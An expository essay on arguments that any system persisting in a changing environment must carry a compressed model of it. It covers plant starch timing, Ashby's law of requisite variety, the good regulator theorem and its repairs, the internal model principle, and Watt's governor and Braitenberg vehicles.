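# Survival, compression and world models: the arguments that an agent must model its environment to persist

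## What it means to persist, to compress and to have a model

Many writers in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), biology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence hold that a system must carry a compressed model of its environment to persist in a changing world. To persist here means to stay within the set of states in which the system still counts as the same working system. A model is a structure inside the system that carries information about the system's environment, and to compress something is to describe it in fewer bits. Some of these writers add that a system with a better model is more of an agent. Others think that persisting doesn't require a model, or requires one only if "model" is used so broadly that it means almost nothing.

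Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that is plant biologists' standard laboratory species, stores starch in its leaves by day and lives on it at night. If it uses the starch too fast, it starves before dawn. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, kept plants on twelve hours of light and twelve of darkness, then started the darkness four hours early or four hours late. Both times, the plants used their starch at a steady rate, adjusted so that it ran out almost exactly at dawn. The same happened when dimmer light halved the starch available at dusk.

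For its starch to last exactly until dawn, the plant has to burn it at a rate equal to the amount stored divided by the hours left. With 12 units of starch and 12 hours to go, it can burn one unit an hour. If darkness falls four hours early, with perhaps 8 units stored and 16 hours to go, it can burn only half a unit an hour.

A plant's chemistry can register the starch in its leaves but not a dawn that hasn't happened yet, so the timing comes from the circadian clock, an internal chemical rhythm of about 24 hours. The clock can be wrong. A mutant with a fast clock uses up its starch about 21 hours after dawn, three hours too soon. When experimenters change the length of the day-night cycle, normal plants still run out roughly 24 hours after the last dawn, regardless of when the next one comes, according to *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch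 turnover*. The clock therefore stands in for the rotation of the Earth, and the plant's food supply depends on it. How the clock acts chemically on the starch was still an open question when Scialdone and Howard (2015) reviewed the models in *How plants manage food reserves at night*.

### Craik's small-scale model and Ashby's essential variables

The idea that organisms carry models goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that thought works in three stages: the nervous system translates outside events into internal symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into action or expectation. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. By a model Craik meant any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His favourite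 example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations as the tides do. Models are useful because they are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing.

Craik tied this to survival. An organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrive. He was describing an advantage, and the stronger claim that an organism *must* have such a model came later.

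The account of survival came from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted a definition that an experimenter could apply by observation alone (*Design for a Brain*, 1952). A man is unharmed if his hair goes from four inches to one, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure goes from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables. To find them, an experimenter starts animals of one species from many different conditions and observes which deviations fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby admitted that this method ranks variables only roughly and draws no sharp line between essential variables and the rest. On his definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour keeps every essential variable within given limits.

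Behaviour is then adaptive if it keeps those variables within their limits. Blood sugar should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and when it drops towards the lower figure, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. A kitten that has learned about fires keeps its skin temperature within limits by moving closer to the fire or further away. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby restated survival in terms of sets. All the states in which a mouse is alive make up its viable set. If a cat acts on the mouse and the resulting state is still in that set, the mouse has survived.

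In 1970, Ashby and his colleague Roger Conant linked persistence to modelling with the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is the part of a system that acts to keep some variable within bounds despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby had in mind the brain as a regulator "for its owner's survival".

### The bare argument

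Without the mathematics, the argument has five steps. The later cases dispute all but the opening one.

1. Disturbances threaten to push a system out of its viable set.
2. To stay inside, the system has to respond differently to different disturbances. (Disputed: a population can spread its members over several types in advance and let some of them die.)
3. Responses that vary in the right way need information about the disturbances. (Disputed: some machines cope with remarkably little, and not all the information a creature has helps it live.)
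4. Memory, energy and time are limited, so the system has to compress the information. (Disputed: people disagree about which information survives the compression, and whether what remains resembles the world.)
5. Therefore whatever persists holds a compressed model of its world. (Disputed: information about a disturbance may fall well short of a model, and "whatever persists" covers a great deal.)

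A granite boulder outlasts any cress without responding to anything. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue from persistence to prediction, and from prediction to compression. They limit the argument to "active persisters", systems that keep themselves organised in an uncertain environment by ongoing regulation, which excludes boulders and anything else that lasts through thermodynamic stability or fast replication. The restriction is sensible, but it greatly narrows the argument. One passage even describes active persisters as systems that persist through prediction, which makes the link from persistence to prediction true by definition. Their conclusion is also weaker than step 5, since they hold that selection *strongly favours* predictive models.

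They do say it would count against them to find an active persister that stays viable in an uncertain environment with limited resources and no predictive compression beyond "trivial reflex arcs". A large part of the dispute is then about how much a reflex can achieve before it stops being trivial.

Replication deserves more attention than a clause excluding it. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, distinguishes surviving by being smart from surviving by being many. A hard drive with an even chance of failing in any given year has zero chance of lasting forever. But if someone adds one independent copy of the data every year and rebuilds any copy that fails, the data's chance of lasting forever rises to about 29 per cent. This scheme doesn't require predicting which drive will fail, though it does require information about which drives have failed. It also depends on the copies failing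 independently. If there is any constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys every copy at once, the data's chance of lasting forever returns to zero.

### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

Steps 3 and 4 speak of information and compression, and three quantities make those words exact.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, roughly the average number of bits it takes to report which one occurred. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits.

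Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A sensor that misreports a fair coin toss one time in ten provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per toss.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store one by one, yet a program of a few thousand bits can print them. K is defined for a single object, unlike entropy, which is defined for a source with probabilities. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so people run an ordinary compression program and treat the compressed length as an upper bound. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also uses a shared version, M(x:y) = K(x) + K(y)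 − K(x,y), which measures how many bits shorter the shortest description of one object becomes when the other is known. M is about 1,000 for two copies of the same random 1,000-bit string and about zero for two unrelated random strings.

In these units step 3 becomes a theorem, at least for a toy case. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) consider a regulator that must produce an outcome matching a fair coin toss. A sensor reads the coin, and an internal channel passes the reading to an actuator, which produces the outcome. If the regulator fails with probability ε, less than one half, the coin and the outcome share at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A chain cannot deliver more information than any one of its links carries, so every link must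 carry at least that much. In their worked example the sensor and the actuator each err 10 per cent of the time and the internal channel 5 per cent, and the regulator succeeds in 78.8 per cent of trials. That success rate requires every link to carry at least about a quarter of a bit, and the sensor, internal channel and actuator carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits respectively.

LuValle and colleagues note that the theorem fails if the challenges are predictable, if the regulator already has the information, if one fixed response works against everything, or if the challenge can affect the outcome while bypassing the regulator. The cress falls under the exception for predictable challenges. Dawn comes every 24 hours, so the plant can rely on a clock that light resets, with no sensor for the coming dawn.

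The converse is false, because an agent can have high mutual information with its environment and still fail, as a kitten would if it always knew where the fire was and always walked into it. When LuValle and colleagues reverse the controller's action, so that it does the opposite of what the reading calls for, every information quantity stays the same but success drops to 21.2 per cent.

Step 4 treats two kinds of compression as one. Lossless compression exploits regularities and lets one recover the original exactly. For example, "01, five hundred times" can replace a thousand characters. The regularities limit how much it can compress, and no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy of its source. Lossy compression drops distinctions. The cress appears to use both. Its clock exploits the regular spacing of dawns, and in the two chemical models that Scialdone and colleagues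 fitted to their data, everything else that affects the rate of starch use is reduced to the concentration of one molecule that tracks the starch.

An agent can survive while leaving much of its environment out of its model, as Eubanks shows with a small game. Each turn the environment is either safe or lethal, and the player may engage with it or sit the turn out. The player must keep accumulating safe turns without ever engaging on a lethal one. Suppose the environment is safe on every even turn and every prime turn, and lethal otherwise. A player that engages only on even turns will live forever without testing any number for primality. The player needs to be only as complex as some survivable part of its environment, however complex the rest is.

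### Four senses of "has a model"

Much of the quarrel over step 5 is about the word "model".

In the strictest structural sense, a regulator has a model if its states correspond to the states of the thing it regulates and change in step with them, though in less detail. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. Conant and Ashby meant roughly this kind of model, and the tide predictor is an example. The cress's clock probably qualifies too, since its cycle runs in step with the day.

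Ruffini requires much less. He defines a regulator R as containing a model of a world W if M(W:R) is greater than zero, up to a small logarithmic term, which means that knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter. No part of R has to change as W changes. Because this kind of model is only *shared information*, it can't really be mistaken. A clock that is reliably three hours fast shares as much information with the time of day as a correct one, even though a plant that relies on it runs out of starch before dawn.

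*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model in terms of beliefs, which can be mistaken. An observer attaches a belief to each internal state of the system. In the paper's version, a belief is a set of possibilities for the environment, without probabilities. These beliefs must *update consistently*, which means that whenever a sensor reading moves the system into a new state, the belief attached to that state must agree with the old belief, revised to account for the reading and for how the environment changes. In this sense, the mutant cress at 21 hours has the false belief that dawn has arrived, though a different observer could attach different beliefs to the same plant. The model may also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain machines that do their job without any apparent model.

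The remaining sense is defined only by *behaviour*. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that state s turns into state s′ if the agent does a. An agent has a world model if this estimate can be derived from its policy, the rule by which it picks an action given its history and its goal. Someone who could set the agent enough goals and watch its choices could then work out the estimate without looking inside the agent. The cress would do badly by this definition, because it has only one goal as far as starch is concerned, and its behaviour reveals little beyond when it "expects" dawn.

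A proof that holds for one of these senses does not automatically hold for the others. Showing that M(W:R) is above zero does not show that R simulates anything, and a policy from which an outsider can recover transition probabilities need not contain a part that looks like a copy of the world.

### Where a survival goal comes from

The argument also requires that the system be trying to keep something within bounds. A survival goal is an objective for the agent or its kind to persist, and it can have three sources.

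A robot's goal can come from the engineer who builds it. The engineer decides which states count as acceptable, and the robot succeeds if it meets that specification. Eubanks doubts that such a goal would last in a machine intelligent enough to rewrite itself, because the machine could also rewrite the rule that makes survival its goal, and no general procedure can determine for every such program whether it will eventually do so.

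Selection can fit organisms for survival without a designer. Ashby's 1956 book describes organisms as "deeply marked" by two billion years in which forms that were bad at surviving disappeared, so that eyes, roots, shells and brains now look like means to survival. Selection often preserves the kind rather than the individual, which is why Ruffini speaks of the persistence of "self or kind".

Alternatively, an observer can attribute the goal to the system. Virgo and colleagues hold that such attribution is always involved, because the set of good states is not a physical property of the system. On their view, even a biologist who talks about an animal's goal is using a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. But an observer can attribute a goal even to a stone. Ashby quotes Pavlov's claim that any material system, including a stone, exists only as long as its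 internal forces balance the external ones. An observer could therefore give the stone a viable set and say that it regulates itself. In its broadest form, the free energy principle comes close to describing everything that persists in this way.

The source of the goal matters to step 5, because whoever or whatever supplied the goal may also have done the modelling. An engineer who knows how a room loses heat can build a thermostat that has no model of heat loss. Similarly, the 24-hour period of the cress's clock is information about the Earth that no individual plant had to gather.

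## The good regulator theorem and its repairs

A regulator with too few responses can't hold anything steady, however much information it has. Ashby made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different values something can take. He proved the law for a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. R tries to keep the number of different outcomes small.

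Suppose that an unheated room would end the night 0 to 7 degrees too cold, with all eight whole-degree shortfalls equally likely. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of variation. A heater that can add either nothing or 4 degrees has two settings, or 1 bit. If it comes on whenever the room would be at least 4 degrees short, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees short, which leaves 2 bits. No other rule for switching the heater can leave less variation. At either setting, different shortfalls give different final temperatures, so at most two shortfalls, one per setting, can lead to the same final temperature. The eight shortfalls therefore lead to at least four final temperatures. To bring the room to the same temperature every night, the heater would need eight settings.

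Measured in bits, the outcome's variety is therefore at least D's variety minus R's. Ashby also proved a version with entropies: H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), where E is the outcome. Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between responses and disturbances, regulation can lower the outcome's entropy by at most the information the responses carry about the disturbances. Someone who switches the same heater by tossing a coin has just as many responses, but the tosses carry no information about the weather, so the outcome's entropy is still at least 3 bits.

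All this requires different disturbances to give different outcomes under a fixed response. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles are enough, because sherry suits both men. In general, if up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under a fixed response, the lower bound drops by log₂ k bits. Good insulation has this effect in a house, because different outdoor temperatures then lead to much the same indoor temperature. Ashby remarks that the world occasionally blocks enough variety for an organism to survive while its regulator does nothing.

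That exception is a large one for survival. If "alive" and "dead" are the only outcomes that matter, many disturbances lead to the same outcome whatever the animal does, so the law may require very little of the animal.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator can satisfy the law of requisite variety without anything one would call a model, for example by using a list that pairs each disturbance with a response. Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that making a model is necessary.

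Conant and Ashby knew that "model" is hard to define. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that keeps only the connections, and they find no natural boundary where models stop. They admit that one could probably make any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

Conant and Ashby's set-up has five parts, which they illustrate with an airport. D is the set of disturbances, such as snow and mechanical emergencies. S is the set of states of the system to be regulated, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. R is the set of events in the control tower. S and R jointly determine the outcome Z, and some outcomes form a good set G. However, they measure success by the entropy of Z, H(Z), rather than by whether Z falls in G. An optimal regulator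 minimizes H(Z). The probabilities of the states in S are fixed, and the regulator is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each response.

The proof has two steps.

1. Take an optimal regulator and suppose that in some state it sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shift a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. This makes the distribution of outcomes more unequal, which lowers its entropy. For instance, moving a tenth of the probability from the second outcome to the first turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.37 bits. But the regulator was supposed to be optimal already, so this can't happen. All the responses it ever makes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
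2. If several responses in a state lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random achieves nothing. Keep one and drop the others. The response is now a function of the state.

The simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby write as a mapping h from S to R. They call this mapping a model and conclude that there is no longer any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must".

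The problem is that even a constant function counts as a model. Suppose a night porter locks the gate every evening, whether or not there is a burglar outside, and the locked gate always prevents theft. The entropy of the outcome is zero, so no porter could do better by Conant and Ashby's measure. The porter's response is a function of the state (burglar or no burglar), so it counts as a model of the burglars. Yet it carries zero bits of information about them, and the porter could do the job equally well without knowing that burglars exist.

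Part of the argument can be rescued by restoring Ashby's 1956 condition that different states always give different outcomes under the same response. If the regulator still achieves a single constant outcome, it must respond differently to every state, so an observer could infer the state from the response. This result covers only which response goes with which state, and leaves open what happens inside the regulator.

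The theorem's measure of a "good" regulator is how low the entropy of the outcome is, regardless of whether the outcome is desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. The outcome has very low entropy, so the thermostat counts as an excellent regulator, although no one could survive in the room. This is awkward because Conant and Ashby wanted to apply the theorem to the brain as an organ of survival, and a dead animal in cold storage also has a very steady temperature.

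### The objections

The mathematician John Baez pointed out on his blog in 2016 that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title. Conant and Ashby partly concede this in their comments on the theorem, where they allow for optimal regulators that are not models and add only that such regulators are unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is harsher and calls it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematical paper. Besides objecting to the definition of a model, he points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge, since its rule takes the state S as input. Real regulators have to work out the state from sensor readings, if they do so at all. When the input is S itself, even a regulator that copies its input to its output counts as a model.

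In the discussion under Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem leaves out ordinary control. A room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z, rather than the weather, the draughts or the number of people in the room, and its action then changes Z again. Harwood answers that the loop can be unrolled into a series of moments, each with its own state, response and outcome. Kennaway isn't persuaded, because a thermostat works in continuous time, with no separate moments. Harwood does accept Kennaway's larger point that the theorem has nothing to do with modelling.

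Conant and Ashby considered feedback, or regulation by error, and called it "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error must occur before the regulator can react to it. For example, a cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood cools. Normally, however, its skin senses cold air first, and the cow warms itself before its blood cools.

People still cite the title of Conant and Ashby's paper as though it were the theorem. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system, and describes the relation between the two as one-to-one. But the mapping Conant and Ashby derive can merge any number of states, and in the porter's case it merges them all.

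### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth asks the same question but makes two changes to the set-up. The simpler change is to give the regulator an input X, such as a set of sensor readings, instead of the state itself. The other is to have the regulator maximize expected utility, its average score on some measure, instead of minimizing entropy. The best response then depends on X only through the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the hidden states given X. Two readings that lead to the same probabilities pose the same decision problem, so there is no reason to respond to them differently. Wentworth wasn't sure that this also holds for minimal entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) later extended the original theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

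This is better, but it shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it had first worked out the probabilities. A table of readings and responses would behave the same way. To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay and a bottleneck:

1. The regulator receives X.
2. It stores something about X in a memory M, and X is gone.
3. It receives further information Y, which determines the task it faces.
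4. It responds, using only M and Y.

Imagine the skipper of a fishing boat who looks at the sky in the evening, writes a note for the morning and forgets everything else. In the morning, the owner announces whether the trip will be short or long. Either trip earns 1 in fair weather. In a storm, a short trip loses 1 and a long one loses 4. A short trip is therefore worth making if the chance of a storm is below 50 per cent, and a long one if it is below 20 per cent.

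| Evening sky | Chance of a storm | Short trip | Long trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | go | go |
| High cloud | 10% | go | go |
| Low cloud | 40% | go | stay |
| Black | 80% | stay | stay |

If the four skies are equally common, a note that records the sky takes 2 bits. If all trips were short, the skipper could write just "go" or "stay". "Go" would be right three times in four, so the note would carry only 0.81 bits. It would be nearly useless as a weather record, because it would not distinguish a 10 per cent chance of a storm from a 40 per cent chance.

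If the owner may also ask for a long trip, the note must also distinguish 10 per cent from 40 per cent. It then needs three possible messages, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, so it carries 1.5 bits on average. It still needn't distinguish a red sky from high cloud, and no further task could make that distinction useful as long as the pay-off depends on the storm and not on the colour of the sky.

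The general proof uses the same two arguments. If two readings give the same posterior over the hidden state, the same plan is best for both on each task, so a memory that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. This assumes that there is a single best plan, though Wentworth says that the conclusion holds without the assumption and the proof is just messier. Conversely, suppose that for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best plan. Then a memory that merged the two posteriors would sometimes lead to the wrong plan. The best memory therefore distinguishes two readings exactly when they give different posteriors, which means it holds only the posterior.

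This result gives both compression and a model, which none of the earlier ones does. The law of requisite variety limits the outcome without specifying what a regulator stores, and a constant is enough to satisfy the 1970 theorem. Here, a penalty on memory makes the regulator discard whatever has no bearing on the hidden state, and the variety of tasks makes it keep whatever does. Without the penalty, the regulator could store everything it observes. With only one task, it would only need to store what to do. Richens and colleagues also rely on a wide range of goals, but they recover the model from an agent's behaviour rather than its memory.

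The result still takes compression as a premise, since Wentworth assumes that memory is scarce and that the regulator uses as little as it can. The code is also arbitrary. The skipper could write A, B or C, none of which resembles a storm. And the hidden state is whatever the pay-offs depend on, so the memory may leave out most of the environment. The skipper's memory holds a single forecast. It would be a world model, meaning a model that predicts how things change, only if the hidden state included how the weather responds to what people do.

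The optimality condition fits survival least well. Suppose the skipper's note no longer distinguishes low cloud from a black sky, and the skipper stays in port on both. The note shrinks from 1.5 bits to 1. If short and long trips are equally likely, the skipper's average earnings fall from 0.35 to 0.325 a day, about 7 per cent. A skipper who only has to avoid bankruptcy could easily absorb that loss. Wentworth's theorem applies to an optimal regulator and has no version here for one that is merely good enough.

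### The internal model principle

Control engineers reached a similar claim separately, starting from feedback, which Conant and Ashby considered inferior. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. It is usually summarized in one sentence: a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. Harwood writes in *The Internal Model Principle* that "every word needs a footnote" in that sentence.

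The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose a room loses heat at a steady rate that would leave it 10 degrees too cold without heating. A proportional controller supplies K degrees of heating for every degree the room is too cold. The room settles at a shortfall of 10/(1 + K), which is 2 degrees for K = 4 and a tenth of a degree for K = 99. The shortfall never reaches zero, because the heating would stop if it did.

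An integrator adds up the error over time, and the controller heats in proportion to the running total. While the room is too cold, the total grows and so does the heating. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, and the controller then supplies the 10 degrees of heating required. If the heater is 5 per cent weaker than its designer thought, the total settles a little higher. If the designer had instead calculated the heat loss in advance and fixed the heating at 10 degrees, the same weak heater would have left the room permanently half a degree too cold.

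The integrator is a model of a constant disturbance in the sense that both obey the same equation. A constant disturbance d obeys d′ = 0, meaning that its rate of change is zero, and so does the integrator's total when there is no error. When there is an error, it drives the total to the right value. If the outside temperature instead falls steadily by 2 degrees an hour, it obeys a different equation from the integrator. A controller that adds 4 degrees of heating per hour for each degree of error will then lag half a degree behind for as long as the fall continues.

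*Lezione 15*, a set of university lecture notes by Iovino, Rampon and Scarabottolo (2016), treats the principle as a generalisation of integral control to any signal that obeys a known linear differential equation. A disturbance that varies as a sine wave obeys d″ + ω²d = 0, where ω sets the frequency, and the controller needs an oscillator of that frequency. For the daily cycle of heat and cold, it would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours, which is roughly what the cress's clock is.

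Francis and Wonham assumed a linear system with fixed laws, a finite number of variables, and disturbances and target signals that follow deterministic equations. They required the controller to keep the whole system stable and bring the error to zero, even if certain parameters of the system changed slightly. Under these assumptions, the controller must use feedback from the regulated variable and must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals. The fixed 10 degrees of heating fails the requirement because a slight change in those parameters would leave an error.

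This result is compatible with Conant and Ashby's claim that control by error always leaves some variation, because the two results are about different situations. The integrator does let the room get cold at first, but its error eventually goes to zero because the disturbance follows a law and doesn't change unexpectedly once the controller has adjusted to it.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle for plain sets and functions, without assuming linearity. He assumes that the combined system of environment, controller and plant (the thing under control) settles into a pattern that the environment's state alone determines. He also assumes that, while the error is zero, the controller runs by its own rules and its states are enough to tell the environment's states apart. It follows that the controller's states move in step with the environment's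 and correspond to them one to one. He illustrates the idea with Mark Twain's river pilot, who learns to "steer by the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes.

This is a much stricter sense of "model" than the 1970 theorem's. The porter's locked gate doesn't meet it, because the porter locks the gate every night whether or not a burglar comes. But Wonham's strong conclusion depends on a strong assumption. He assumes that the controller's states reveal the environment's states, which is already close to assuming that the controller has a model.

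Wonham notes that the formal results cover linear systems but only certain nonlinear ones, and his set-theoretic version is a template that others would have to fill in case by case. One difficulty with nonlinear systems arises when the environment oscillates as sin ωt and the plant responds to the cube of that signal. Since sin³ ωt = (3 sin ωt − sin 3ωt)/4, a linear controller with an oscillator only at the environment's frequency can't cancel the effect. It needs another at three times that frequency, which corresponds to nothing in the environment and comes from the way the plant distorts the signal. Wonham also leaves open questions about adaptation and learning, which are presumably what a brain is for.

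### A belief that ignores the evidence

The integrator is a model because it shares a disturbance's law of motion, while the skipper's note is a model because it stores probabilities. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects these two senses of "model".

Their definition makes the structural sense of "model" exact. A simpler system is a model of the original if simplifying the original's state and then advancing the model one step gives the same result as advancing the original one step and then simplifying. A model must therefore be able to run by itself, with its current state determining its next one. For example, a clock with 24 hourly states can be modeled by a machine that alternates between "even" and "odd", because an even hour always leads to an odd one and an odd hour to an even one. A machine with the states "day"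 and "night" isn't a model of the clock, because "day" sometimes leads to "day" and sometimes to "night".

The map can also be read backwards, so that the state "even" corresponds to a set of twelve possible hours, which we can call the machine's belief about the time. When the machine moves to "odd", the belief becomes the other twelve hours, as it should if an hour has passed. Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever one self-running system models another in their sense, an observer can consistently interpret the modelling system as doing Bayesian filtering, which means tracking a changing hidden state by revising beliefs based on observations. The beliefs here are sets of possibilities without probabilities, as in the theorem for embodied agents.

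The controller is a rather poor Bayesian, though. Observations never affect its beliefs, because it runs by its own rules once the error is zero. Its beliefs also can't overlap, so if one state stands for "ten or eleven", no other state can stand for "nine or ten o'clock". The skipper's note has roughly the opposite strengths, since it depends entirely on evidence but doesn't describe how the weather develops from hour to hour.

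Baltieri and colleagues also examine which assumptions the older proofs depend on. Concluding that the controller models the *environment* requires assuming that, once regulation has succeeded, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system of environment, plant and controller. They find this assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, the controller models the whole system, which they regard as the stronger result.

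The definition still counts a controller with only one state as a model of any system, because every system can be mapped onto a single point. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both the principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that systems which use no internal model satisfy them, so neither is evidence that an agent needs one. This seems right about the 1970 theorem. It is only partly right about Wonham's version, because his controller has to tell the environment's states apart, though a sceptic could reply that this is not the same as *using* a model of them.

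Noise creates a more practical difficulty. The principle requires a controller that can ignore its input once the error is zero. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller can't do this if it relies on error feedback in a noisy world and only has to stay within a margin, because it must keep reacting to the noise to stay there. Most of the survival problems Ashby described are of this kind. For example, meals and exertion keep disturbing blood sugar, so the body can never stop measuring it.

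## Machines that regulate with no evident model

A controller that must keep reacting to its errors may need little more than a mechanism for reacting. Some philosophers and roboticists have concluded from such machines that regulation needs no model, and that much of cognition may not need one either. Their standard example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills to keep steam engines at a steady speed.

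The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. If the load on the engine drops, the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the load grows, the flywheel slows, the arms sink and the valve opens.

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with one that a programmer might design for the same job. The programmed version measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the required change in pressure and how far to move the valve, moves the valve and starts again. Watt's governor has no such steps and no symbols for speed or pressure. Van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like Watt's governor than like the program.

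He described the arms with an equation adapted from the one for a pendulum:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − kθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g gravity, l the length of the arms and k the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right represent the outward push of the spin, gravity and friction. Once the arms have settled, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so each speed fast enough to lift them produces a different angle. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 54 degrees when it makes 55.

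If the governor has a model of anything, it is most likely in the arm angle. The governor has no model of a constant load by the standard of the internal model principle, because it contains no integrator. Under a heavier load, the valve has to stay further open, so the arms must hang lower and the flywheel settles at a slightly lower speed.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), argues that it does. On his account, representation involves a thing represented, a state that stands in for it, and a user that relies on the state as a stand-in. In the governor these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve. A turning wheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could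 use.

Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word is unnecessary, because these explanations already account for the valve's movements through an angle that follows the speed. Van Gelder also said that correlation alone doesn't make the angle represent the speed, or the reverse. Bechtel agrees, so his account includes a user.

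Van Gelder then questioned even the correlation, because the arms lag behind the flywheel whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel thinks the lag only means the angle partly misrepresents the speed. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in holding that a state can represent something it rarely or never matches. If engineers build an instrument to detect radiation leaks, its alarms represent leaks even if no leak ever occurs.

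Van Gelder's main argument was that the arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict between this mutual influence and representation, and he seems right. A speedometer affects a car's speed through the driver and still shows that speed.

Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, and he calls it a very low-level representation. It carries information about the present speed, but not about what the speed would be if the valve opened further. It changes under a heavier load only after the load has slowed the flywheel. The angle therefore satisfies step 3 of the bare argument, which requires information, but it falls well short of a world model.

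### Vehicles, robots and an evolved agent

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles that are simpler still. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. Suppose a wheel's speed is 10 minus the brightness at its sensor. With a lamp ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right 4. The left wheel then turns at 4 and the right at 6, so the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. It stops in front of the lamp, where both sensors read 10.

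The vehicle regulates its distance from the lamp, and any model it has would have to be in its two wires. If each sensor speeds up its wheel instead of slowing it, the vehicle turns away from lamps. Braitenberg called the approach love and the retreat fear. He warned that people who see only the behaviour tend to overestimate the complexity of the machinery behind it.

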